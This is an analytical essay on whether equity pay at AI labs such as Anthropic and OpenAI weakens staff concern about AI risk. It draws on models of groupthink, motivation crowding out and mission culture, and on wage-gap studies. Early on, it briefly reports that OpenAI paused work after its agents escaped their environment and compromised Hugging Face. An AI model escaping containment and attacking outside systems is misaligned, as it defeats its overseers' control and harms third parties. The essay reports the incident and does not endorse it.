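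An Anthropic employee replied that the company had already promised, in its safety policy at the time, to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. The employee expected a pause to be stressful mainly because of whatever danger had prompted it. Another commenter thought that most staff could carry on much as before, since the people who run servers or clean data don't care a lot what their work is for. A more pessimistic reader expected any single lab's pause to fail even if its staff were content, because its rivals would catch up and train new researchers.

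Events in 2026 count against the strongest form of the pause argument, that equity makes every pause impossible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to a staff letter.

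The steps did not ruin shareholders either. OpenAI's reported valuation kept rising into November, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the newly listed Anthropic as a $1 trillion company. Investors may have expected the work to resume soon. A halt with no end date would test both the staff and the share price much harder.

More than 1,200 lab employees had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of July. It urged Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had talked to didn't want a pause. Signing therefore put little of their equity at immediate risk, as the equity view predicts. But an employee with no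 shares might have preferred the same wording, since one lab stopping would do little good if its rivals carried on.

Some people give up equity. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

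### When it pays to believe that the danger is small

Dana knows the danger and weighs it against her money. Equity could also change how large she thinks the danger is. If she believes it is small, she can look forward to the money and feel good about her work. Bénabou (2013) shows in *Groupthink* how such beliefs can spread through an organization even if everyone in it responds sensibly to their own incentives.

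His model describes a group working on a shared project.

1. Everyone receives the same good or bad news about the project, so nobody has a reason to copy colleagues who might know more.
2. Each person accepts the news or, if it is bad, may find a way to discount it.
3. Each decides whether to keep working. People who have accepted bad news stop, and those who have denied it carry on.
4. While they wait for the outcome, they enjoy or dread the future they expect.
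5. The outcome arrives, and what each person gets depends partly on their own choice and partly on everyone else's.

For example, suppose that when everyone works on the project, each member gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. The chance that it is good is 80% until bad news arrives. A fifth of each person's result depends on their own choice and the rest on their colleagues' choices. Carrying on takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.1. Hope or dread counts for a quarter as much as the result a person expects.

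If everyone else accepts the news, they stop work, and someone who also accepts it gets 0. Someone who denies it keeps working alone and loses 0.1 from effort and 0.2 from damage, but gains 0.25 from false hope in the meantime. The total is −0.05, so denying the news is worse for them than accepting it.

If everyone else denies the news, their work costs a realist 0.8, and dreading this adds another 0.2, for a total of −1. A denier suffers the same 0.8 and adds 0.2 of damage and 0.1 of effort, so the real losses come to 1.1. But the denier feels hope worth 0.15, which brings the total to −0.95. (The hope is smaller than before because people who habitually brush off bad news can't fully trust their own optimism, so they fall back on the original 80%.)

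| | Accept the bad news | Deny it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone else accepts it | 0 | −0.05 |
| Everyone else denies it | −1.00 | −0.95 |

The same group could therefore settle into realism or denial after the same news. Its members would all be better off as realists, but once the others are in denial, nobody wants to be the only realist. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only when other people's denial makes things worse for you. If their optimism helps you, as it might in a sports team, the bad news is less painful and easier to accept.

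In the model, equity makes success more valuable. If a good project is worth 1.5 instead of 1, a lone denier's false hope is worth 0.375, which is more than the 0.3 they lose by denying. People then deny the bad news even if everyone around them accepts it. Denial also spreads more easily when people's fortunes depend heavily on their colleagues. If success were worth 1 again and nine-tenths of each person's result depended on their own choice, a realist among deniers would lose only 0.125, compared with 0.95 for the deniers, and would have no reason to join them.

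Managers' mistakes usually hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt managers, so Bénabou expects denial to spread mostly from the top down. He cites the staff of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, who had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved the money, though they could have at nearly any point. He also cites the employees of Bear Stearns, an investment bank that failed, who held 30% of its stock until the last day. People who had privately seen the danger and cared only about money would have sold.

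Bénabou's model fits AI labs imperfectly. If AI killed everyone, people without shares would die too, and resigning would not protect anyone. The model would then predict denial among the public as well, with equity adding to it at the labs. It also predicts that lab staff play down bad news, but many have been doing the opposite. Five days after Anthropic's listing, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

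If lab staff are in denial, it is probably about their own employer rather than the dangers of AI. An employee can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still overestimate how well their employer will handle it. That overconfidence would protect the value of their shares almost as well as thinking AI was safe.

### Whether a stake changes people's judgment

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, randomly assigned 98 business students to opposite sides of a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages, then guessed what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, with a reward for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the exercise, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average.

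In another version, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap shrank to about $4,700, small enough to be due to chance, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

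These results are a reason to doubt lab employees who say they know about the conflict of interest but don't notice it affecting them. Expertise may not help much, since Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced negotiators and trial lawyers can have the same bias. But plaintiffs expect to argue for one side, whereas a lab evaluator's job is to find problems, and the evaluator's reputation may depend on finding them.

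Some of the evidence Bénabou collects involves money more directly. In one experiment, people who would profit from a high future price predicted different prices from people who would profit from a low one, even though both were paid for accuracy. A study of the American housing bubble found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak, and slower to sell when prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The managers seem to have believed what their industry was telling its customers.

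Another study, *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018), tested whether owning financial assets changes people's political views. It recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 election. A randomly chosen group received about $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian assets, or in vouchers to buy shares, and were encouraged to trade every week for up to seven weeks. In the control group, 36% chose parties skeptical of peace talks and 25% chose parties that favored them. Voters given assets or vouchers were 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to choose the skeptical parties and 4 to 6 points more likely to choose those that favored talks.

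The effect was at least as strong among people whose holdings the researchers had cashed out before election day, so the voters weren't simply protecting their investments. It was still present in voting intentions a year later, and holdings of $50 had almost as much effect as holdings of $100. Participants came to expect more economic benefit from a peace agreement.

Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment in England for *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. According to their account on VoxEU, they gave 1,560 of 2,700 adults £50 each to invest over six weeks. People who traded real company shares with real money moved to the right on questions such as inequality and the role of luck in success, by 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also became about 7.5 points more likely to support letting people invest their national insurance savings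 in the stock market.

The researchers detected no effect when participants traded with imaginary money. Assets tied to the results of American sports teams had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The performance of participants' investments made little difference. Participants seem to have become more familiar with the stock market and more confident that ordinary people could invest successfully in it.

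Both experiments show that small investments can change opinions on matters well beyond the investments, but neither shows that owners ignore dangers to what they own. The Israeli investors seem to have become more aware of the economic risks of conflict, and by the same logic an AI shareholder might worry more about an accident that would ruin the company. Dana's stake is 800,000 times as large as the smaller Israeli one, but she already thinks about AI all day, so she probably has less to learn from owning shares in an AI company.

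No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the risk beliefs of lab staff who hold different amounts of equity. The nearest evidence is a survey, described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that asked AI researchers what worried them most. Only about 3% mentioned existential risk, and the proportion was similar in universities and industry, which gives no sign that working for a company makes people less concerned. But industry includes many companies that are not frontier labs, and people can think a catastrophe quite likely without naming it as their greatest worry.

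### Ways to reduce the conflict

A lab could afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of equity. A commenter on Scholl's proposal put mid-level pay for engineers and researchers at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it equity. Replacing that equity with cash would therefore cost roughly $600 million a year for a thousand employees, or under $30 million for fifty evaluators. Equity packages have grown since, but a lab worth a trillion dollars could pay several times that amount.

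Paying evaluators only in cash would make them harder to recruit. They would have missed the enormous rise in Anthropic's shares while their colleagues became rich. Carlsmith worries that if safety jobs paid much less than other research jobs, they would lose strong researchers who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. Someone would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and any pay difference would make it harder to move between teams. Another proposal is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought the world huge benefits. It would reward staff for the right outcome, but a trusted judge would have to decide when that had happened.

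Staff can also diversify by selling some of their shares and buying other assets. If Dana sold three-quarters of hers, the 30% fall would cost her $3 million instead of $12 million. Anthropic's staff can't do this yet because of the lock-up. Broad investment funds also hold AI companies, though an employee can influence the value of their own employer far more than the value of the rest of the market.

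Selling shares would not resolve everyone's conflict of interest. In April 2024 Scholl said that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI, and asked him whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, replied that his wife, Anthropic's president, had no plan to sell all her shares. He said the decision was hers and the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought selling would do little to reduce the conflict, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company she ran.

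Karnofsky's openness lets readers judge how far to discount what he says about AI companies. If the experiments with litigants are a guide, disclosure probably helps the person who makes it less than it helps readers. At almost no cost, a lab could borrow the method that worked for the litigants and require evaluators to write out the best case against a release before they approve it.

Outside evaluators don't own the lab's shares, but they may depend on it for fees or for access to its models, and they usually see less than employees do. Bénabou recommends that organizations protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because people may not want to listen afterwards. OpenAI's former exit agreements had the opposite effect, because departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company risked losing their vested equity.

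No frontier lab appears to have announced that it will pay its evaluators only in cash. When Scholl made the proposal, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were advertising safety roles with equity.

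## The view that high pay erodes concern over time

*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 3 August 2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei was worried about new recruits coming to Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. The claim took up one sentence of an article about researchers moving between labs, some of whom wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing. It spread within hours, mostly as a joke, with replies collected by The Next Web including "Local man discovers economy". The engineer Gergely Orosz replied more seriously that Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other lab. The headline of Landymore (2026), *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, went well beyond anything Axios had attributed to Amodei.

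Three weeks later Axios repeated the worry, again citing an unnamed source, possibly the same person. Neither article quotes Amodei on it. Orosz's joking reply doesn't refute the worry, because if some people choose jobs by pay, the highest payer should expect to attract many of them.

A year earlier, as Burleigh reported, Amodei had been proud of how many staff turned Meta down. The two statements are compatible because the refusals came from people already at the company in 2025, while the worry is about people who joined later. Even if the Axios report is accurate, it is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic has stopped caring about the danger of AI.

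The case for erosion needs a starting point at which the concern was real, and Anthropic's early years supply one. Nolan reports that the company had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its first employees came from the community of people working on AI safety, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls a recruiter asking, in late 2022 or early 2023, whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, since all the co-founders had. It would have been an odd question to put to someone who had come for the shares. (Vendrov was writing from memory, about a junior job he saw for a short time.)

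By November 2026, three former employees of Anthropic and two other people who knew the company had told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Prominent people in AI safety had broken with Anthropic before the listing. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

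Getting rich also does not necessarily stop people from thinking about money. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, told Axios that engineers with large amounts of equity ask surprisingly often what would happen if their luck changed.

A lab could lose its concern in three ways. It could hire people who care less (dilution), pay people in a way that weakens their own motives (crowding out), or stop being a place where newcomers learn to care (a change of culture). People who say that money has corrupted a lab usually mean crowding out, which has the weakest support of the three in economic theory.

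### Dilution

A hypothetical lab has 500 early employees, of whom 400 (80%) are mission-driven. It then hires another 4,800 people, of whom 1,920 (40%) are mission-driven. The mission-driven share of the whole staff is now 44%, or 2,320 of 5,300. Nobody has changed their mind, and the lab has nearly six times as many mission-driven employees as before, but most of the colleagues an early employee meets are now there for other reasons.

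Decisions can shift by more than the average does. If the lab picks five employees at random to decide something by majority vote, mission-driven people will outvote the others 94% of the time in the early lab and only 38% in the later one. Real labs don't pick decision-makers at random, and early staff tend to hold the senior jobs. If the original 500 kept half of the influence, mission-driven people would still have 60% of the total.

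Anthropic has grown about that fast. The Information reported that its headcount rose from 85 to 300 during 2023. The reporter Stephanie Palazzolo put it at around 3,000 in May 2026, and by the listing in November it was 5,300. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee had been there for roughly nine months, which would mean that half the staff arrived after about February. Even if everyone from the end of 2023 had stayed, they would be less than 6% of the company.

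Growth alone doesn't lower the share of mission-driven staff, though. If 80% of the newcomers had been mission-driven, the share would have stayed at 80%. The 40% is invented, and no lab appears to have published a real figure. There are reasons to expect the share to fall, since the AI safety community is small and a company hiring thousands of people needs salespeople, accountants and data-center engineers as well as safety researchers. An accountant who took the job for the pay may still do it well, and hiring one isn't a sign of decay.

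### Crowding out when pay carries news about the job

Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model adds pay and concern together, so a bonus can never make a worker care less. Psychologists have long reported experiments in which bonuses seemed to have that effect. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed two quite different explanations of how this could happen to sensible people.

The explanation in Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, starts from an employer who knows more about a job than the worker does. The employer knows how unpleasant the job is and chooses a bonus. The worker has only a rough impression of the job, sees the bonus, and asks why anyone would offer it. They accept if

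*p*(*V* + *b*) ≥ expected cost of the effort

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the worker apart from pay, and *b* is the bonus. The expected cost depends partly on *b*, because employers offer more for jobs they know to be unpleasant.

Suppose a worker is certain to succeed at a job and values success at 30. They think the job's burden is equally likely to be 20 or 60, which averages 40, so they would refuse to do it for nothing. A bonus of 20 would leave them 10 ahead if their estimate of the burden stayed the same. But suppose the offer makes them think the higher burden is 70% likely. The expected burden rises to 48, so they still accept but expect to be only 2 ahead. If the employer later asks them to do a similar job with no bonus, they expect to end up 18 behind, compared with 10 behind before the bonus was offered.

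This is why Bénabou and Tirole say that rewards encourage people weakly in the short run and discourage them once the rewards stop. They illustrate the reverse with Tom Sawyer, who got other boys to pay him to let them whitewash a fence.

The theory fits frontier labs in one respect but badly in others. Labs know things about their unreleased models that a recruit can't, so a researcher offered a very large sum to join a particular team might well wonder whether others had already refused. But high pay has a more obvious explanation, which is that other labs are bidding, so a recruit can infer little about the work from it. Bénabou and Tirole also show that generous fixed pay can be good news, because an employer wouldn't risk it on a worker it expected little from. A grant that vests over time is closer to fixed pay than to a bonus for each finished task.

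Besides, this worker loses enthusiasm for the job, which is different from concern about AI. Someone who sees a huge offer as extra pay for dangerous work could become more frightened.

### Crowding out when pay spoils the credit for doing good

Three years later, Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, dropped the well-informed employer. Here people know their own motives when they act, but nobody else does, and they care what others think of them. A person decides how much good to do, *a*, when each unit of it earns a reward, *y*. In slightly simplified notation, they choose *a* to maximize

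(*v* + *w·y*)·*a* − *C*(*a*) + *p*·E(*v* | *a*, *y*) − *q*·E(*w* | *a*, *y*)

For a researcher doing safety work at a lab, the terms are as follows.

- *v·a* is the satisfaction of the work itself. The more the researcher cares about AI going well, the larger *v* is.
- *w·y·a* is the value of the pay. It depends on the reward, *y*, and on how much the researcher wants money, *w*.
- *C*(*a*) is the time and trouble the work takes.
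- *p*·E(*v* | *a*, *y*) is the pleasure of seeming to care. E(*v* | *a*, *y*) means how much people think the researcher cares, once they have seen the work and the pay. The weight *p* is larger if the researcher minds about this a lot, or if many people are watching.
- *q*·E(*w* | *a*, *y*) is the discomfort of seeming greedy, with its own weight, *q*.

If the work is unpaid, people who see a lot of it can only conclude that the researcher cares. If it is well paid, they may be looking at someone who likes money. They split the credit between the two motives, and the larger the reward, the less of it goes to caring. When caring and greed vary independently from person to person, the fraction of credit that survives is

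1 / (1 + *y*²*s*²)

where *s* is how widely people differ in greed, divided by how widely they differ in caring. If people differ equally in both, a reward of 1 halves the credit for caring and a reward of 2 leaves a fifth of it.

The effect on behavior can be large. Suppose the average person has *v* = 2 and *w* = 1, the disutility of the work is *a*²/2, and everyone cares about seeming good (*p* = 4) but not about seeming greedy (*q* = 0). The average amount of good done is then 2 + *y* + 4/(1 + *y*²).

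| Reward | From caring | From wanting money | From wanting credit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

A modest reward makes people do less, and the employer has to offer about 3.7 before they do as much as they did for no reward. If people also hate to look greedy, even a tiny reward can sharply reduce how much they do. A lab that pays millions may be well past the range where rewards have this effect, in which case its staff still do plenty of work and it loses only the part they used to do for honor.

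In this model, high pay reduces what people gain by showing concern about AI. Their concern itself, given in the column for caring, stays the same.

The version closest to real erosion comes from Bénabou and Tirole, who suggest that a person's audience may be themselves some years later. People forget exactly what they felt when they made a choice, but they remember what they did. Mira, the researcher with 200,000 stock units, might remember that she stayed at the lab for four years and that it made her rich, but not how much the danger of AI influenced her decision to stay. If she concludes that she never cared very much, she loses one reason to act as though she did, because doing so no longer confirms what she believes about herself.

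The same reasoning works in reverse for staff who object or resign, because for them doing good means losing money instead of earning it. Someone who gives up unvested shares looks indifferent to money, and their reputation gains in that respect even if onlookers can't tell how much of the decision was concern about AI. As the share price rises, staff should therefore get less credit for staying and more for leaving.

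### A culture that stops teaching people to care

In Besley and Ghatak's earlier model, workers already had their motives and looked for an employer to match. *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017) instead assumes that people pick up their motives at work.

1. A share *m* of the staff is mission-driven. A small fraction of them, *u*, lose heart and from then on work only for money.
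2. The employer, who wants only profit, decides whether to spend money on something that mission-driven staff value. Besley and Ghatak mention a cosmetics firm that gives up animal testing. A lab might hold back a model for more tests.
3. Workers decide whether to make an effort. If the employer has paid for the mission, effort gives mission-driven workers an extra satisfaction.
4. A fraction *r* of the staff leave. Their replacements care only about money on arrival, and each learns the job from a randomly chosen colleague. A newcomer with a mission-driven mentor may take up the mission, and is likelier to if mission-driven people seem better off. Those who don't learn from a mentor may still pick up the attitude of the staff in general.

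When *u* is small, the share of mission-driven staff changes by approximately

*r·m*(1 − *m*)(2*G* − 1) − *u·m*

in each period, where *G* is the chance that a newcomer finds the mission-driven way of life the more attractive one. If the employer pays for the mission, *G* is above one half and the share can grow. If the employer stops, being mission-driven has no advantage, *G* is exactly one half, and the first term disappears. Only the slow loss is left.

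So everything turns on whether paying for the mission is profitable. Suppose that a worker who makes an effort brings in $100,000, and that the effort costs workers anything from nothing to $200,000 in trouble, spread evenly. Paying for the mission costs the employer $5,500 per worker and gives each mission-driven worker who makes an effort satisfaction worth $50,000. In thousands of dollars, a bonus of *b* then gets effort from *b*/200 of the ordinary workers and (*b* + 50)/200 of the mission-driven ones, and the employer's profit per worker is

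(100 − *b*)(*b* + 50*m*)/200 − 5.5

The best bonus is 50 − 25*m*, so the employer pays a smaller bonus when it has more mission-driven staff. Without the mission, it pays a bonus of 50 and makes $12,500 per worker, whatever its staff believe.

| Mission-driven share | Profit per worker with the mission | Profit per worker without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $19,000 | $12,500 |
| 44% | $13,100 | $12,500 |
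| 20% | $9,600 | $12,500 |

The two profits are equal when 40% of staff are mission-driven. Above that share, even an employer who doesn't care about the mission spends money on it, and in the long run nearly everyone becomes mission-driven, as long as few people become disillusioned. Below it, the employer doesn't spend the money, and mission-driven staff eventually disappear. Dilution can therefore start a change of culture. At the imaginary lab where the share fell from 80% to 44%, keeping the mission is still more profitable by $600 per worker, but one more round of careless hiring would make it more profitable to drop the mission.

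Growing revenue can also move the threshold. Besley and Ghatak conclude that the threshold rises when each unit of output sells for more, and that missions should therefore survive mainly in less profitable firms. In the example above, it rises only if the mission also gets more expensive. If a worker's effort brings in $150,000 and the mission still costs $5,500, the threshold falls to 28%, because the extra effort of mission-driven staff is worth more. If the mission's cost also doubles to $11,000, the threshold rises to 54%, and the lab at 44% gives up its mission.

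The second case seems more realistic for a frontier lab. Holding back a model for a month loses more revenue when the model earns more. According to Fore, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The same caution will cost more next year if the company keeps growing.

One kind of motivation, simply not minding the work, dies out in this model whatever the employer does. People who have it will work without a bonus, and an employer with enough of them stops paying bonuses. But it gives them no advantage over their money-minded colleagues, so newcomers have no reason to copy them. The motivation disappears even where the employer would earn more by preserving it, because the employer can't credibly promise to reward it later. A lab that relies on its researchers' love of the puzzle and spends nothing on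 what worries them would be in this position.

A lab can slow this loss of concern by hiring people who already care, since they replace those who stop caring. Anthropic long found such people in the AI safety community, so its falling-out with some of that community could affect its supply of such recruits as well as its reputation.

Founders can also bring a company past the threshold. A founder who pays for the mission regardless of profit gives mission-driven staff an advantage from the start, so their share of the workforce grows even from zero. Once that share is high enough, a successor who wants only profit will keep the mission because it is profitable. Besley and Ghatak's example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose ethical rules many people expected Unilever to abandon after buying it. If the founder sells before then, the new owner drops the mission and the culture fades.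 A regulation that forces the company to act on the mission for long enough has the same effect as a committed founder.

Amodei still runs Anthropic, and Fortune quotes him as saying that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on its culture. On the day of the listing he said that an obsession with safety had been in the company's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In Besley and Ghatak's model, by contrast, newcomers inherit no concern from the founders and have to learn it from their colleagues. If the company stops paying for what it says it values, some newcomers still learn that concern, but too few to make up for the colleagues who lose it.

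Besley and Ghatak assume that the staff stays the same size and that newcomers learn from established colleagues. If Kedrosky is right about Anthropic, half the possible mentors had worked there for less than nine months. The model probably overstates how sturdy a fast-growing lab's culture is.

Besley and Ghatak's work also does little to support the view that high pay itself is to blame, since they stress how an employer organizes rewards rather than how large the rewards are. A lab could make its whole staff rich and keep its culture, as long as it continued to bear the costs of its mission.

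### Telling them apart when a lab grows fast and lists its shares

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, in who changes and in when.

| Explanation | While the lab grows fast | After it lists | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilution | New hires care less than early ones did, but no individual changes | The share falls further if rich early staff leave and the lab replaces them with people who care less | The same early employees grow less concerned |
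| Pay as news about the job | People with unusually large offers expect to dislike the work | Enthusiasm drops when the large grants run out | Staff stay just as keen on smaller grants |
| Pay spoiling the credit | Staff make fewer visible sacrifices as their pay becomes well known | A sudden drop when newspapers publish what they are worth, except among people who give the shares away | Private and public concern fall together |
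| Change of culture | Newcomers come to resemble the team they join | Concern fades slowly after the lab cuts what it spends on the mission, whatever the share price does | Concern falls while the lab keeps paying for the mission |

A stock market listing makes staff wealth public in a day, whereas culture in Besley and Ghatak's model decays only as fast as staff lose their commitment to the mission. If 3% of mission-driven staff lost that commitment each year after a lab dropped its mission, their share would take about 23 years to halve. A collapse in concern within months of a listing would therefore need some other explanation.

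A survey of the whole company would be nearly useless for detecting this erosion. Suppose that half of the 400 mission-driven early employees in the imaginary lab lost their concern entirely. The company-wide share would fall from 44% to 40%. It would be about as low if nobody had changed but 36% of the newcomers had been mission-driven instead of 40%. Only in the first case, though, would the lab have lost half of the mission-driven people among its most senior and influential staff. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to survey the same employees anonymously every year, with the same questions, and sort the answers by when each person joined.

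They would also have to keep asking people who left. If 100 of the 400 mission-driven early staff resigned in alarm, the mission-driven share of those remaining would drop from 80% to 75%, which could look as though money had calmed some of them. People can also grow calmer because of what they learn, so researchers outside the labs who follow the same evidence and own no shares would be a fair comparison. If their concern fell by as much, equity would not be needed to explain the drop among lab staff.

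The accounts Nolan gathered link the trouble at Anthropic to its growth, which points to dilution or a change of culture more than to wealth changing individuals. But they come from five people, at least three of whom had already left.

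## Do people worried about AI accept lower pay?

People who put concern about AI above money can be expected to sometimes earn less than they could elsewhere. The pay they give up, their mission discount, is hard to measure because a lab's payroll shows what a researcher earns there but not what they would have earned in a job they turned down.

Comparing average pay at different employers doesn't show whether people accept less money for work they prefer, because abler people earn more everywhere. Suppose a biologist, Ana, could earn $100,000 at a firm that keeps its research secret or $75,000 at one that lets her publish. Ben, a less able biologist, could earn $70,000 or $52,500 at the same firms. If Ana chooses to publish and Ben doesn't, she earns $75,000 and he earns $70,000. Anyone who saw only those two salaries would think that firms pay scientists extra to publish. In fact, either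 of them would earn 25% less by publishing, and Ana accepts the lower pay.

### Several offers to the same scientist

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999; journal version 2004), Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers that different employers had made to the same person. He surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research jobs, nearly all before they started the job they chose. Sixty-six of them had at least two research offers, for a total of 166 offers with an average salary of a little over $60,000.

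When Stern compared each person's offers with one another, jobs that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less. This discount remained after Stern adjusted for bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects, but it was smaller and less certain without the university jobs. When Stern ignored who had received each offer, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The biologists also ranked their offers, and only 16 of 53 put the same job first for both pay and freedom to choose projects.

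The true discount could be larger than a quarter. A firm that lets its scientists publish may hear of discoveries sooner and share the profit with those scientists as higher pay, which would hide part of the discount. But more than nine in ten of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that didn't. Publishing also builds a reputation, so a biologist who gives up $15,000 a year to publish may expect to earn the money back later.

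Scientists also differ a lot in what they would give up. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates how they would trade publishing against pay. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing for no extra pay, while some others would hardly have given it up for any amount. Candidates valued publishing more if they wanted to contribute to society and less if they cared more about money. Average wages are misleading because of candidates who, like Ana, thought themselves very able. They valued publishing more but also required higher pay, even in jobs that allowed it.

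### Lower wages for greener work

Publishing mostly benefits the scientist's own career, so it is an imperfect stand-in for wanting AI to turn out well. Environmental concern is a closer one. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, asked 300 people online how environmentally sustainable 95 economic sectors seemed, and counted the top fifth as sustainable. They then looked up wages in records of the entire Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. Their main results cover men, because Sweden's military had tested most men's cognitive and other skills at enlistment.

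Men in sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than similar men in the same occupation and year. The gap was 13% in occupations that exist in almost every sector. Workers in sustainable sectors were also better educated and scored higher on ability tests, so a comparison that ignored ability would have understated the gap.

The pay gap was only about 5% among people who had worked in both kinds of sector, and closer to 10% among those who had stayed in one. This would be expected if the people who switch care least about the difference, as in Barigozzi and Burani's model.

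Some other feature of green jobs could explain the lower pay, so Krueger and colleagues checked the most likely ones. Workers in sustainable sectors did not work shorter hours. Their wages grew too slowly to close the gap, which was still substantial after ten years in the job. Within the same industry, the firms with the best environmental ratings paid about 4% less than the others, and firms paid more in years when bad news hurt their reputation. None of these tests is decisive, but it is unlikely that all of them would support the same conclusion by coincidence. In an earlier summary, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2025) reported that the gap was larger for white-collar workers and those with high cognitive skills, which describes nearly everyone at an AI lab.

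Discounts of this size would be very hard to detect at a lab, because changes in the value of employees' shares can be far larger. A commenter on Scholl's proposal gave a range for mid-level staff's pay packages, the middle of which is about $850,000. On a package of that size, an 8% discount is $68,000 a year and a 25% discount is about $210,000. The average Anthropic employee's stake rose by $9 million in one week of November 2026. A researcher who accepted a 25% discount in 2024 could easily be richer now than one who refused it, depending on which company's shares each received.

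Stern's method would still work if researchers valued all their offers on the same day. Sought-after AI researchers often have several offers at once, so a survey asking them to do this would be cheap, but nobody appears to have run one.

### What people give up outside the labs

The biggest pay gaps are between labs and everyone else. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and earnings. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the top 1% in universities earned $301,000 and $392,000.

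Those are different people, so Ana's problem applies. A better comparison is between researchers who left a university for industry and similar researchers who moved to another university. The first group's earnings rose by 63% relative to the second's. An academic who could have moved to industry but didn't therefore earns about 39% less than if they had, a bigger discount than Stern's biologists accepted. The data stop in 2021, so they don't cover the bidding for researchers in the past few years.

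Researchers who moved to industry also published 65% fewer papers a year. Some may have wanted to keep publishing and taken the money as compensation. Others, like many of the industry-bound PhD candidates whom Sauermann and Roach surveyed, may not have missed publishing.

Firms also especially want the most able researchers. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 18,000 first-time authors who submitted papers to a leading AI conference. They compared people whose papers were accepted with people whose similarly rated papers were rejected, and found that acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies over the next three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. The six include Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of computer science PhDs working in universities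 three years after graduating fell from 61% to 47%, while the share at those six companies doubled to 11%.

New AI PhDs have an even stronger financial reason to join industry. Fortune (2025) cites MIT figures showing that 70% took private-sector jobs in 2023, up from 20% two decades earlier. Many had been living on stipends of about $40,000 a year.

Academics may accept lower pay for reasons other than worry about AI, such as tenure, students or a free choice of topics. People who take lower-paid government jobs may also have other reasons. In an older survey of AI PhDs by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, 31% said they would consider a government job and 75% an academic one. They rated government below both universities and companies for professional culture, technical challenge and control over their own research, so someone who joins a government AI institute may be giving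 up these things as well as pay.

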